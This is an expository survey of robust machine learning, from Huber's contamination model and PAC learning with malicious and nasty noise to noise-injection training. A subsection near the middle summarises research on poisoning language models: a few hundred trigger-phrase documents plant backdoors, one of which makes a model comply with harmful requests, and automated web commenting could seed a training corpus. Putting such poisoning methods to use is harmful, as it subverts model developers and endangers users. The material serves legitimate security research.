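# Robust machine learning in the 1990s and early 2000s and its relation to adversarial robustness

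## What robustness meant before adversarial examples

In machine learning, robustness is how little a model's performance suffers when its training data or inputs differ from what its designers expected. Since 2013, when researchers showed that small calculated changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, the word has often appeared in the phrase "adversarial robustness", which means how well a model withstands changes chosen to make it fail. The wider problem is older, and in the late 1980s theorists were already asking how many false examples a learning algorithm could tolerate. Engineers in the 1990s trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and then had to make them work in noise. By 2004, spammers were rewriting their messages to get past learned filters.

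### Classifiers and the assumption behind them

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. For a scanned digit, each number gives the brightness of one pixel, and the label is a digit from 0 to 9. For an e-mail, each number might record whether a particular word occurs, and the label is spam or legitimate. The function contains adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. A learning algorithm sets them using training data, which consists of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their correct labels y₁, …, yₙ.

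To set the parameters, the algorithm needs a score for how badly it is doing. The loss L(θ, x, y) is that score for a single example. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Most algorithms use a smoother version that also charges something for right answers given with little confidence, because a smooth function has a slope that the algorithm can follow downhill. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data:

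$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

This average stands in for what the designer cares about, the loss on test inputs, which arrive after training. Using it this way assumes that every example, during training and afterwards, comes independently from the same probability distribution. If that holds, the training examples are a fair sample of future inputs, and with enough of them, a low training loss should mean a low loss on test inputs too.

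*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons a decision based on data can turn out worse than expected. A model may overfit by learning the accidents of a small sample, which can happen even when the training data come from the same source as the data it meets in use. The conditions of use may differ from the source of the training data. Or the training data may contain errors that make them misrepresent their source. Work on robustness deals mainly with the last two problems, where the training data don't represent the conditions of use.

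### The older meaning in statistics

Statisticians had the word first. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, recalls a meeting at which George Box reminded John Tukey that he, Box, had invented the term and could define it however he liked. Tukey's contribution was to see the problem clearly. In 1960 he showed that some standard procedures are extremely sensitive to departures from their assumptions that are too slight for anyone to notice in the data. Peter Huber, who had just moved to statistics from pure mathematics, built a theory on this in a paper of 1964. In his contamination model the observations come from a mixture,

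$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon H,$$

where P is the distribution that the statistician assumes, H is an unknown distribution of gross errors, and ε is the fraction of the data that H supplies. Huber looked for the estimator whose worst performance over the possible H is least bad, which makes his answer a minimax one. When Buja and Künsch (2008), in *A Conversation with Peter Huber*, put it to him that robustness means paying a price up front as insurance against disaster, he credited the idea to another statistician, Frank Anscombe.

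A second concept from this literature, the breakdown point, measures how much contamination an estimator can tolerate. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace it to work by Frank Hampel in 1968. A set of MIT lecture notes, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), defines it for finite samples as the largest fraction of the values that can be replaced with arbitrary numbers while the estimate stays within some fixed bounds. For example, the measurements 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 have a mean and a median of 10.0. If the last value is misrecorded as 1,000, the mean jumps to about 208. A larger error could move it arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point of the mean is 0. The median is still 10.0, and it would stay within the range of the correct values even if two of the five were wrong. For large samples, its breakdown point approaches one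 half.

No estimator that shifts with the data, as the mean and median do, can tolerate half of the values being false. An opponent could build a sample in which one half clusters around 10 and the other half around 10,000, and it would be impossible to tell from the values which cluster is real. Huber thought that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50 per cent was as foolish as uncritically using a procedure with a breakdown point below 5 per cent.

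### Three questions about a disturbance

Most problems that have been called robustness problems can be classified by whether the disturbance enters the training data or the test input, whether it is random or worst-case, and whether it changes a few examples arbitrarily or every example slightly.

Timing matters because it settles who moves last. Errors in the training data are already there when the learning algorithm starts, so the algorithm can look for them and try to undo them. A disturbance at test time meets a finished model, which can no longer respond. Blanchet and colleagues express the difference with two formulas. Write Q for a probability distribution over examples and E_Q for the average under it:

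$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}} E_Q[L] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\theta}\,\max_{Q\in\mathcal{B}} E_Q[L]$$

The formula on the left applies to contaminated training data. The set R contains the clean distributions that might underlie the contaminated sample, and the statistician can be optimistic and choose the one that allows the best fit, which tends to mean giving outliers less weight. The formula on the right applies to changes after training. The set B contains the conditions the model might face in use, and the designer prepares for the worst of them. Trimming outliers and preparing for hostile inputs both count as robustness, but they have opposite effects on the solution.

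When an attacker is involved, corrupting a model's training data is called poisoning, and altering an input to the trained model so that the model misclassifies it is called evasion. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes a 2008 example of poisoning in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. A spammer who pads a message with words typical of legitimate mail to get it past a trained filter is attempting evasion. Security researchers sometimes use other names for this distinction; *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* uses "causative" for the manipulation of training data and "exploratory" for the exploitation of a trained classifier. A careless labeller or a bad microphone can do similar damage without an attacker.

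A worst-case perturbation, the allowed change that hurts a model most, can do far more harm than random noise of the same size, which is drawn without regard to the model. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. Let every pixel change by 0.01, up or down. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about √784 × 0.01, or 0.28. If someone who knows the weights chooses the directions, every change pushes the total the same way and it moves by 7.84, 28 times as far. The gap grows with the number of pixels. A model can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

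Worst-case analysis does not require an enemy, though. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, use "adversary" to include natural causes. An engineer who knows only the size of a disturbance may also want a guarantee that holds for every disturbance of that size. This approach is pessimistic because the model gives up some performance under likely conditions to be safe under unlikely ones.

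Huber's model lets a small fraction of the observations change arbitrarily and leaves the rest untouched. Chao and Dobriban study the case where every observation may change slightly. Their example is tissue images from several hospitals, where each hospital's imaging technique shifts all its images slightly without creating outliers. If X is the clean observation and X′ the disturbed one, Huber's model limits the probability that X and X′ differ, while Chao and Dobriban's limits the average distance between them.

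The distinction changes which method is best, because a method that is robust in Huber's sense may offer no protection against small changes to every value. Chao and Dobriban proved that for estimating the centre of normally distributed data under such shifts, with squared error as the loss, the ordinary sample mean is exactly minimax optimal, however large the permitted shift. The mean is optimal here even though a single wild value can ruin it. A cleverer estimator has little to gain because if a faulty instrument adds 0.1 to each of the five measurements above, the mean and the median both rise by 0.1, and no inspection of the data will reveal the error.

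### Measuring small changes, and the modern objective

To say that an input has changed only slightly, one needs a measure of size. A norm is such a measure for a vector, and three of them recur in this field. For the vector (3, −4):

- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, 3 + 4 = 7;
- the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(9 + 16) = 5;
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, 4.

The choice of norm determines which changes an opponent can make within a given limit. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation allows every pixel of an image to change, each by no more than the limit. A limit on the ℓ1 norm caps the total change, so an opponent can concentrate it on one pixel or spread it over many. The ℓ2 norm lies between them. It is based on squared changes, so one large change counts for more than many tiny ones with the same total. The perturbation set, S, is the collection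 of changes that an opponent or nature can make. It need not come from a norm. For a spam filter, it might consist of all ways to add at most ten words to a message.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. For example, an altered picture of a 3 still looks like a 3 to a person, but the classifier labels it an 8. Making such an input is an evasion attack, and the attacker usually searches S for the most damaging change. Adversarial training trains the model on these inputs with their correct labels. It recomputes the inputs as the model changes, because those that cause errors at one step may no longer do so a few hundred steps later.

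Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure the form in which most later work states it. For a finite set of training examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

For a given example and parameter setting, the maximum finds the allowed perturbation δ with the highest loss, which is the attacker's problem. The minimum then finds the parameters that give the lowest average of these worst losses over the examples, which is the defender's problem. A low enough average guarantees that no perturbation in S changes the model's answer on these examples, but the guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside S.

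For neural networks, the inner maximum is hard to compute exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by taking repeated small steps along the sign of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, moving back into S whenever a step leaves it. If the search misses the true maximum, the guarantee no longer holds. Adversarial training also has the familiar drawback of usually lowering accuracy on unaltered inputs, as NIST notes.

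If S contains only the zero perturbation, the formula reduces to ordinary training. If an average over randomly drawn δ replaces the maximum, it describes training on noisy inputs. The formula does not cover poisoning, where the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) may themselves be corrupted. The two meanings of robustness have at least one source in common, the statistician Abraham Wald. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives like this formula back to him, and his book on decision theory was among the first that Huber read when he took up statistics.

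The table arranges eight lines of work from 1988 to 2006 by date and by the three questions. Some do not fit neatly into its columns. For instance, in training on noisy inputs, the designer adds the disturbance, and deleting a feature alters few features but the size of the change may be large. The table also classifies the 1988 case differently from NIST, which lists it among early evasion attacks although its errors enter through the training examples.

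| Case | Date | Training data or test input? | Random or worst-case? | A few examples arbitrarily, or every example slightly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from partly corrupted examples | 1988 | Training data | Worst-case | A few, arbitrarily |
| Neural networks trained on noisy inputs | Early to mid-1990s | Training inputs, by design | Random | Every example, slightly |
| Penalties on sensitivity in digit recognition | Early 1990s | Test input | Neither; small changes in general | Every example, slightly |
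| Adaptive filter with a worst-case guarantee | 1990s | Training data, as they arrive | Worst-case | Any observation, within a limit on total energy |
| Speech recognition in noise | 1990s | Test input | Mostly random | Every recording, sometimes heavily |
| Margins as robust optimisation | 1990s to early 2000s | Training inputs, standing in for test inputs | Worst-case | Every example, slightly |
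| Spam filtering as a game | 2004 | Test input | Worst-case | Any spam message, at a cost per change |
| Training against deleted features | 2006 | Test input | Worst-case | Every example, a few features removed |

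## Learning when an opponent corrupts some of the training examples

Statisticians had asked how many false observations an estimate could tolerate. In the 1980s, computer scientists began asking the same question about learned rules, and a new, exact definition of learning let them prove exact answers.

### What it means to learn a rule

Leslie Valiant proposed the definition in 1984. An unknown target rule c labels every possible input positive or negative. The learning algorithm, or learner, knows only that c belongs to some class of rules, for example all rules of the form "this word occurs and that one does not". It receives examples whose inputs come from an unknown distribution D and whose labels come from c, and it outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that h and c disagree on a new input from D. The learner succeeds on the class if, for every target in it and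 every distribution D,

$$\Pr[\,\text{error}(h)<\varepsilon\,]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here ε is the error that the user will accept, whereas in Huber's formula it was the contaminated fraction. The user also accepts a probability δ that an unlucky sample spoils the result. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the hypothesis must be more than 90 per cent accurate with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This is why the framework is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An efficient learner must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

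Success under every distribution is possible because the training and test inputs are both drawn from D. An input that is rare in training is also rare in the test, so a mistake on it adds almost nothing to the test error.

*Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) dropped the first version's assumption that every example is correct. Each time the learner asks for an example, it gets a correct one with probability 1 − β. With probability β, an opponent chooses the example and can falsify both the input and the label. The opponent knows the target rule, the distribution and the current state of the learner's computation, and has unlimited computing power. Valiant suspected that learning under these conditions would be feasible only at very low error rates.

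Michael Kearns and Ming Li turned the suspicion into theorems, which they first presented in 1988. Their full paper, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, defends assuming an all-knowing opponent on practical grounds. Errors may be rare in a real system, but a hardware fault can corrupt data unpredictably. It would also be odd to require learners to work for any distribution of inputs and then assume that the errors have a convenient form.

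### When chance flips the labels

Random classification noise is much milder than corruption by an opponent, so comparing the two shows how much the opponent's freedom matters. In this model, which Angluin and Laird (1988) studied in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, a teacher gives the wrong label with probability η, independently each time, and never alters the input.

Suppose that a hypothesis has true error R. It disagrees with a noisy label either when the hypothesis is wrong and the label right, or when the hypothesis is right and the label wrong. The total probability of disagreement is

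$$R(1-\eta)+(1-R)\,\eta\ =\ \eta+(1-2\eta)R$$

For any η below one half, this grows with R, so the noise does not change the ranking of hypotheses. At a noise rate of 30 per cent, the true rule disagrees with 30 per cent of the labels, and a rule with 10 per cent error disagrees with 34 per cent. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will still find a good one if it has enough data to distinguish disagreement rates of 30 and 34 per cent.

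How much is enough follows from the factor 1 − 2η, by which the noise shrinks the gap between good and bad rules. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves a version of Angluin and Laird's bound for a finite class H:

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

For a class of about a million rules (2²⁰), with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 5,500 examples at a noise rate of 10 per cent, 88,000 at 40 per cent and 8.8 million at 49 per cent. At 50 per cent the labels are random, so no amount of data helps.

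Even with enough data, finding the best rule can be slow. Angluin and Laird had an efficient method for some simple classes, and over the next few years other researchers found methods for a handful more, each with its own argument. Kearns gave a general method in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (journal version 1998). In the statistical query model, the learner can only ask for probabilities, such as how often a word is present and the label is positive, and each answer may be off by a small tolerance. It never sees individual examples. Kearns proved that any class that can be learned efficiently this way can also be learned efficiently from examples with random label noise, at any noise rate below one half.

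The proof works by correcting the query answers for noise. For some queries, such as "does this rule disagree with the label?", flipping the label always changes the outcome. If the true probability of a yes is P, the noisy sample gives η + (1 − 2η)P, as above, and the learner can solve for P. With 20 per cent noise, an observed 26 per cent means a true value of (0.26 − 0.20)/0.6, or 10 per cent. The inputs to any query can be divided into those where the label affects the outcome, which need this correction, and those where it doesn't, where noise has no effect. If the learner doesn't know η, it can try many values and keep the hypothesis that best fits the noisy sample.

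One of Kearns's examples is learning a rule of the form "these k features must all be present" when the total number of features is much larger than k. An earlier algorithm by David Haussler removed a feature as soon as it was absent from one positive example. This works with clean data, but a single false label can remove a feature that belongs in the rule. Kearns's version removes a feature only if it is absent from positive examples more often than a small threshold allows. By Kearns's analysis, the number of examples this version needs grows with the cube of k, while the number Haussler's needed grew in proportion to k.

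Nearly every class that researchers could then learn efficiently from clean data could also be learned from statistical queries. The notable exception was parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of certain hidden positions contain a 1. Clean examples of a parity rule form an easily solved system of linear equations, but a few false equations ruin the solution. Kearns proved that no efficient learner can find parities from statistical queries, and knew of no efficient method that could learn them from noisy labels.

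All of this depends on every label having the same chance of being false. An opponent has no reason to spread errors so evenly.

### Kearns and Li's limit

Kearns and Li worked with a variant of PAC learning that has two sources of examples, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. The hypothesis must have error below ε on each, and the opponent can replace an example from either source with probability β. Their Theorem 1 states that learning is possible only if

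$$\beta\ <\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The proof constructs two different situations that produce identical data. It uses two possible target rules, c₁ and c₂, and four inputs, u, v, w and z. Both rules label v positive and z negative, but c₁ labels u positive and w negative, while c₂ does the opposite. Almost any class worth learning contains two such rules.

Let the positive source return v with probability 1 − ε and, with probability ε, whichever disputed input is truly positive. Let the negative source return z with probability 1 − ε and the other disputed input with probability ε. A hypothesis then has error below ε on both sources only if it classifies all four inputs correctly.

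The opponent's strategy is simple. Whenever there is a chance to replace a positive example, the opponent returns the disputed input that is truly negative, and on the negative source the one that is truly positive. The positive source then behaves as follows:

| Input returned as positive | Probability if the target is c₁ | Probability if the target is c₂ | Value for ε = 0.1, β = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
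| v | (1 − β)(1 − ε) | (1 − β)(1 − ε) | 9/11 |
| u | (1 − β)ε | β | 1/11 |
| w | β | (1 − β)ε | 1/11 |

The two middle columns are identical when β = (1 − β)ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε). The negative source works the same way, with z in place of v. At this error rate, the learner sees the same distribution of examples whichever rule is true. A hypothesis that is right about all four inputs under c₁ is wrong about u and w under c₂, so a learner that succeeds with probability 1 − δ when the target is c₁ must fail with at least that probability when it is c₂. The same argument applies at higher error rates, because the opponent can return honest examples whenever it has more chances to corrupt than it needs.

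The limit on the share of corrupted examples is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, for 90 per cent accuracy, and 1/101, or just under 1 per cent, for 99 per cent accuracy. More data or computing power won't raise the limit, because the proof holds for any amount of either.

The argument resembles the one about the two clusters around 10 and 10,000, where no estimator could identify which half of the data was real. The threshold is far below one half here because the learner has to be right about rare inputs as well as common ones. Diochnos shows this more simply with a single source and only two inputs. The first input, whose label is undisputed, makes up 90 per cent of the honest data, and the second makes up 10 per cent. The opponent uses the whole allowance on the second input, so that it appears equally often with each label. If chance had flipped 9 per cent of the labels instead, the second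 input would still have carried the right label 91 per cent of the time.

Kearns and Li remarked that their results also hold for randomized hypotheses, but Theorem 1 does not, because a hypothesis that guesses at random on u and w has an error of only ε/2, whichever target is true. How much randomness can help in general stayed open for decades. Theorem 1 implies that with malicious errors at rate β, the lowest error a learner can guarantee with a deterministic hypothesis is about β/(1 − β). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that randomized hypotheses cannot achieve less than half of this error, but with samples of a reasonable size their own method achieved only six sevenths of it. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) achieved one half, with a method that is efficient whenever the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples can be found efficiently. The improvement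 carries over to deterministic hypotheses if no single input is common enough to recur in the data. The factor of two in Theorem 1 therefore comes entirely from putting so much probability on one disputed input, which would be unusual for data such as photographs.

### How close a learner can get

Minimising disagreements works against an opponent as well as against random labels, provided β is below ε/4. In Kearns and Li's proof, the true rule disagrees with an example only when the opponent has interfered, which happens less than ε/4 of the time. A rule with error ε or more on one of the sources disagrees with at least 3ε/4 of the examples from that source, even if every false example agrees with it. With ε = 0.1, these limits are 2.5 and 7.5 per cent, so any rule that disagrees with no more than 5 per cent (ε/2) of the examples from each source has an error below ε on both. For the class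 of a million rules above, about 4,200 examples from each source are enough.

That leaves a gap between ε/4 and ε/(1 + ε). *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* studies this gap and proves that any learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. Here Δ is the distance between the actual error rate and the limit, ε/(1 + ε), and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Close to the limit, minimising disagreements needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples, which is much more when d is large, and for some distributions a cleverer algorithm needs fewer.

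Learners that receive only positive examples tolerate far fewer errors. Many early algorithms learned this way, and with clean data they lose little by it. Suppose that there are n features and the target is "feature j must be present", for some unknown j. The learner mostly receives an input with every feature present, and occasionally one that is missing a single feature other than j. The opponent supplies the input missing only j as often as each of the others appears, so all n targets produce the same data. Kearns and Li showed that this limits the tolerable error rate to at most ε/(n − 1) when δ is small. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.1 per cent, down from 9 per cent. Random labelling errors could produce the same data, so the limit applies to random noise as well, although a learner with both positive and negative examples could tolerate random noise at rates near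 one half. A few negative examples would reveal j, because they would all lack that feature.

For some classes, a fast algorithm can reach the better limit. If the label depends only on how many features are present, a learner can count the positive and negative examples for each number of present features and predict the majority label. This method tolerates malicious errors up to a rate of ε/8.

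Other classes seem to be hard because of limited computing time. Kearns and Li gave a general method for making a learner tolerate more errors. If the learner needs s clean examples, they run it repeatedly on fresh samples of size s, in the hope that one sample is free of errors, and then test all the resulting hypotheses on new data. This method handles error rates on the order of (ln s)/s. For conjunctions, which are rules that require some features to be present and others absent, it tolerates a rate of roughly (ε/n) ln(n/ε), which shrinks as the number of features n grows. An exhaustive search would tolerate a rate proportional to ε for any n, but it might take exponential time.

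Kearns and Li showed that this gap might be unavoidable by linking it to set cover, an NP-hard optimisation problem. Given a collection of sets, each with a weight, the problem is to find the selection with the lowest total weight that together contains every element. Kearns and Li assign a feature to each set and turn each element into a negative example that lacks exactly the features of the sets containing it. A conjunction that requires certain features then rejects all the negative examples only if the corresponding sets cover every element. The positive source usually returns an input with every feature present, but with a probability equal to the weight of set j it returns one that lacks only feature j. The conjunction's disagreement with the positive source is then the total weight of the selected sets.

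Finding an accurate conjunction thus amounts to finding a low-weight cover. An efficient learner that outputs a conjunction and tolerates malicious errors at rate ε/r yields a cover whose weight is at most 2r times the minimum. The best method known when Kearns and Li wrote, which repeatedly adds the set that covers the most new elements per unit of weight, guarantees only a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of elements. An efficient learner for conjunctions that tolerated an error rate proportional to ε would have guaranteed a constant factor, which would have been a breakthrough on the set cover problem.

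### When the opponent also picks the examples

Valiant's opponent can replace an example with anything, but the examples it can replace are chosen at random. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) removed that restriction. Its opponent sees the whole clean sample, then chooses which examples to replace and what to replace them with. Only the number of replaced examples is still random, and it averages a fraction β of the sample.

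The ability to remove true examples roughly doubles the damage. In the proof Blanc recounts, two targets differ on a single input, which makes up 2β of the distribution. The opponent changes the label on half of that input's appearances in the sample, which uses up the allowance of β. The input's labels are then evenly split whichever target is true, and if the hypothesis gives it the wrong label, the error is 2β. Choosing the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest training examples achieves an error of about 2β, so the bound is tight for deterministic hypotheses. Blanc proved that the best possible error for randomised hypotheses is 3β/2, or β if the learner can tailor its method to a known distribution.

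The table compares the three models when 10 per cent of the examples are open to corruption and the distribution is unknown.

| Model | Who picks the examples | What can change | Lowest error a learner can guarantee | The same, with coin-flipping hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Chance | The label, which always flips | As low as desired, given enough data | As low as desired |
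| Malicious noise | Chance | Anything | About 11% | About 5.6% |
| Nasty noise | The opponent | Anything | 20% | 15% |

These are limits on what can be learned from the data, and they differ by less than a factor of three between malicious and nasty noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) were the first to compare the two models for efficient learners, in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* They found that whether nasty noise is harder depends on what the learner may assume about the distribution.

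If a learner has to work for every distribution, malicious noise and nasty noise are equivalent, in that any class efficiently learnable with malicious noise at some rate is efficiently learnable with nasty noise at the same rate. As Blanc states it, the conversion raises an error of τ to about τ(1 − β) + β, and in general no conversion can do better. One way to read the formula is that the examples the opponent leaves alone look like a clean sample from a slightly different distribution, and the learner works for that distribution too. The opponent has removed a fraction β of the original distribution, and the hypothesis may be wrong on all of that part.

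The equivalence fails when the learner only has to work for one fixed distribution. Blanc and colleagues prove that for any factor r, such as a million, an efficient learner can learn some class to high accuracy with malicious noise at some rate, but no efficient learner can reach even 51 per cent accuracy on that class with nasty noise at 1/r of that rate. The result assumes, as cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

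Part of the explanation is that a malicious opponent leaves evidence. If the same input appears in the sample as both positive and negative, the learner can infer that at least one of the two examples came from the opponent, and such clues are valuable for these specially built classes. A nasty opponent can hide the contradiction by removing the genuine example. Blanc and colleagues also consider learners that ignore contradictory pairs, as many natural ones do, and for these the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of two. The enormous gaps therefore occur in classes that theorists designed to produce them, and it would be surprising to find one in practice.

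### Poisoning a language model

Security researchers study the same problem under the name of poisoning. Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from noise by who picks the examples. With noise, chance decides which examples the opponent may alter, while a poisoner chooses them within a budget. By that test, nasty noise is close to poisoning. The theory would lead a reader of current work to expect the danger to depend on the fraction of the data that the attacker controls.

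Until recently, researchers who poisoned language models also measured the poison as a fraction of the training text, for instance 0.1 per cent. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption that this fraction is what matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on an amount of text proportional to its number of parameters, and the two smallest sizes also on half and on double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does, which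 in this case was producing gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens, less than a 50,000th of the 9 per cent in the worked example above. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. There the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the attack needed about as many poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000.

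This is consistent with Kearns and Li's theorem, which limits how much corruption a learner can tolerate and still guarantee a low average error. PAC learning takes that average over inputs drawn from D, and ordinary users almost never type the trigger string. If the trigger occurs in one input in a billion, failing on it every time adds only one billionth to the model's error, so the model still counts as having learned successfully under the PAC definition. Keeping corruption far below the 9 per cent limit therefore does not protect against a backdoor.

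The four-point construction also suggests why the number of poisoned documents matters here and the fraction does not. To create confusion about u and w, the opponent has to match the honest examples of those inputs one for one, and their number grows with the sample. A made-up trigger has no honest examples, so more clean text trains the model on other things without contradicting what it learns about the trigger from the poisoned documents. This is probably only part of the explanation. Souly and colleagues note that larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. In their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

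*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) uses a simple model to show how a backdoor can leave ordinary behaviour nearly unchanged. The model is a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of a weighted sum. The trigger adds αv to an input, where v is a direction that the clean classifier ignores and α is the trigger's strength. Adding v/√α to the weights shifts the score of a triggered input by about √α‖v‖², which grows without limit as α increases. Meanwhile, the change to the weights shrinks towards zero, and so does its effect on ordinary inputs.

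If an attacker wanted to make a model worse at everything, the fraction of corrupted examples would matter again, as it does in Kearns and Li's work. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this case in language models. Its experiments add growing proportions of gibberish, or of text that switches from English to French, to the training data of models of four sizes, then measure how well the poisoned models predict clean text.

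*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in a training corpus after collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which is a lot of work by hand but feasible with automated commenting.

Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a model helpful and safe, and whether more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies both questions in models that act as agents. It measures the attack's success again after each of three later stages of training. Its experiments include poisoning rates below 0.1 per cent in a 4-billion-parameter model, but with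 only one training run per setting at those rates.

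## Training neural networks on noisy inputs

The previous section covered learners whose data someone else had corrupted. Around 1990, neural network researchers were deliberately adding noise to their own training inputs, because networks trained that way often did better on new data.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The weights are the network's parameters. Large networks overfit easily, and one popular remedy was to make them smaller. Jocelyn Sietsma and Robert Dow tested this remedy in a 1991 paper. They trained large networks on a classification task and then removed the units that contributed nothing, such as those that gave the same output for every training pattern. They measured how well the networks generalised by testing them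 on noisy versions of the training patterns and on new patterns from the same classes.

Sietsma and Dow found that networks pruned to the minimum size still classified the training set correctly but generalised worse than larger ones. Adding random noise to the inputs during training improved generalisation. It also left fewer units they could remove, which suggests that the noise made the network use more of its units.

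*Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs* (Reed and Marks, 1999) explains that if fresh noise is added each time a pattern is presented, the network never receives exactly the same input twice, so it can't simply memorise the training set. It has to give similar outputs for all the inputs near a training pattern, which tends to help because most functions of practical interest are smooth.

### What the noise adds to the objective

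*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) turned this intuition into a formula. In the single-output case, a network y(x) is trained to minimize the squared error (y − t)², where t is the correct answer, but it receives x + ξ in place of x. The entries of the noise vector ξ are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance η².

If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the output at the noisy input using derivatives at the clean one:

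$$y(x+\xi)\ \approx\ y+\sum_i \xi_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

Putting this into the squared error and keeping terms up to the second power of the noise gives

$$(y-t)^2+2(y-t)\sum_i\xi_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}+\Big(\sum_i\xi_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2+(y-t)\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

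The next step is to average over the noise. The second term disappears because each ξᵢ averages to zero. In the last two terms, the product ξᵢξⱼ averages to η² when i = j and to zero otherwise. Averaging over the data as well, the objective becomes

$$E\big[(y-t)^2\big]+\eta^2\,E\Big[\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2+(y-t)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}\Big]$$

Andrew Webb had already reached this point in 1993. (Bishop's paper has an extra factor of ½ on the second-derivative term, apparently by mistake, since the expansion doesn't produce one.) The formula is awkward to use directly because the second-derivative term can be negative, so the total has no guaranteed lower limit.

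Bishop argued for dropping the second-derivative term, which contains the factor (y − t). If ⟨t|x⟩ is the average correct answer over all examples with input x, this factor averages to y − ⟨t|x⟩ over those examples. Without noise, the function with the lowest squared error is exactly ⟨t|x⟩. Noise adds terms proportional to η², which move the best function away from ⟨t|x⟩ by an amount of order η². At the minimum, y − ⟨t|x⟩ is therefore of order η², and since the second-derivative term is also multiplied by η², it is of order η⁴. With η = 0.1, that is of order 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the squared-derivative term. The argument holds even when the errors on individual examples are large, as long as they average out at each input.

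What remains is

$$E\big[(y-t)^2\big]+\eta^2\,E\Big[\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The second part penalises a network whose output changes quickly when its inputs change. It is a form of regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler or smoother models, and belongs to the family called Tikhonov regularisation. If the network has several outputs, the penalty is summed over all of them. For the cross-entropy loss, which is common in classification, Bishop derived a similar penalty that divides each squared derivative by y(1 − y).

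For a linear model, the derivatives are the weights w, so the penalty is η²‖w‖², where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm. Statisticians called this penalty ridge regression, and neural network researchers called it weight decay. The formula is exact in this case for noise of any strength, because the higher derivatives it neglects are zero for a linear function.

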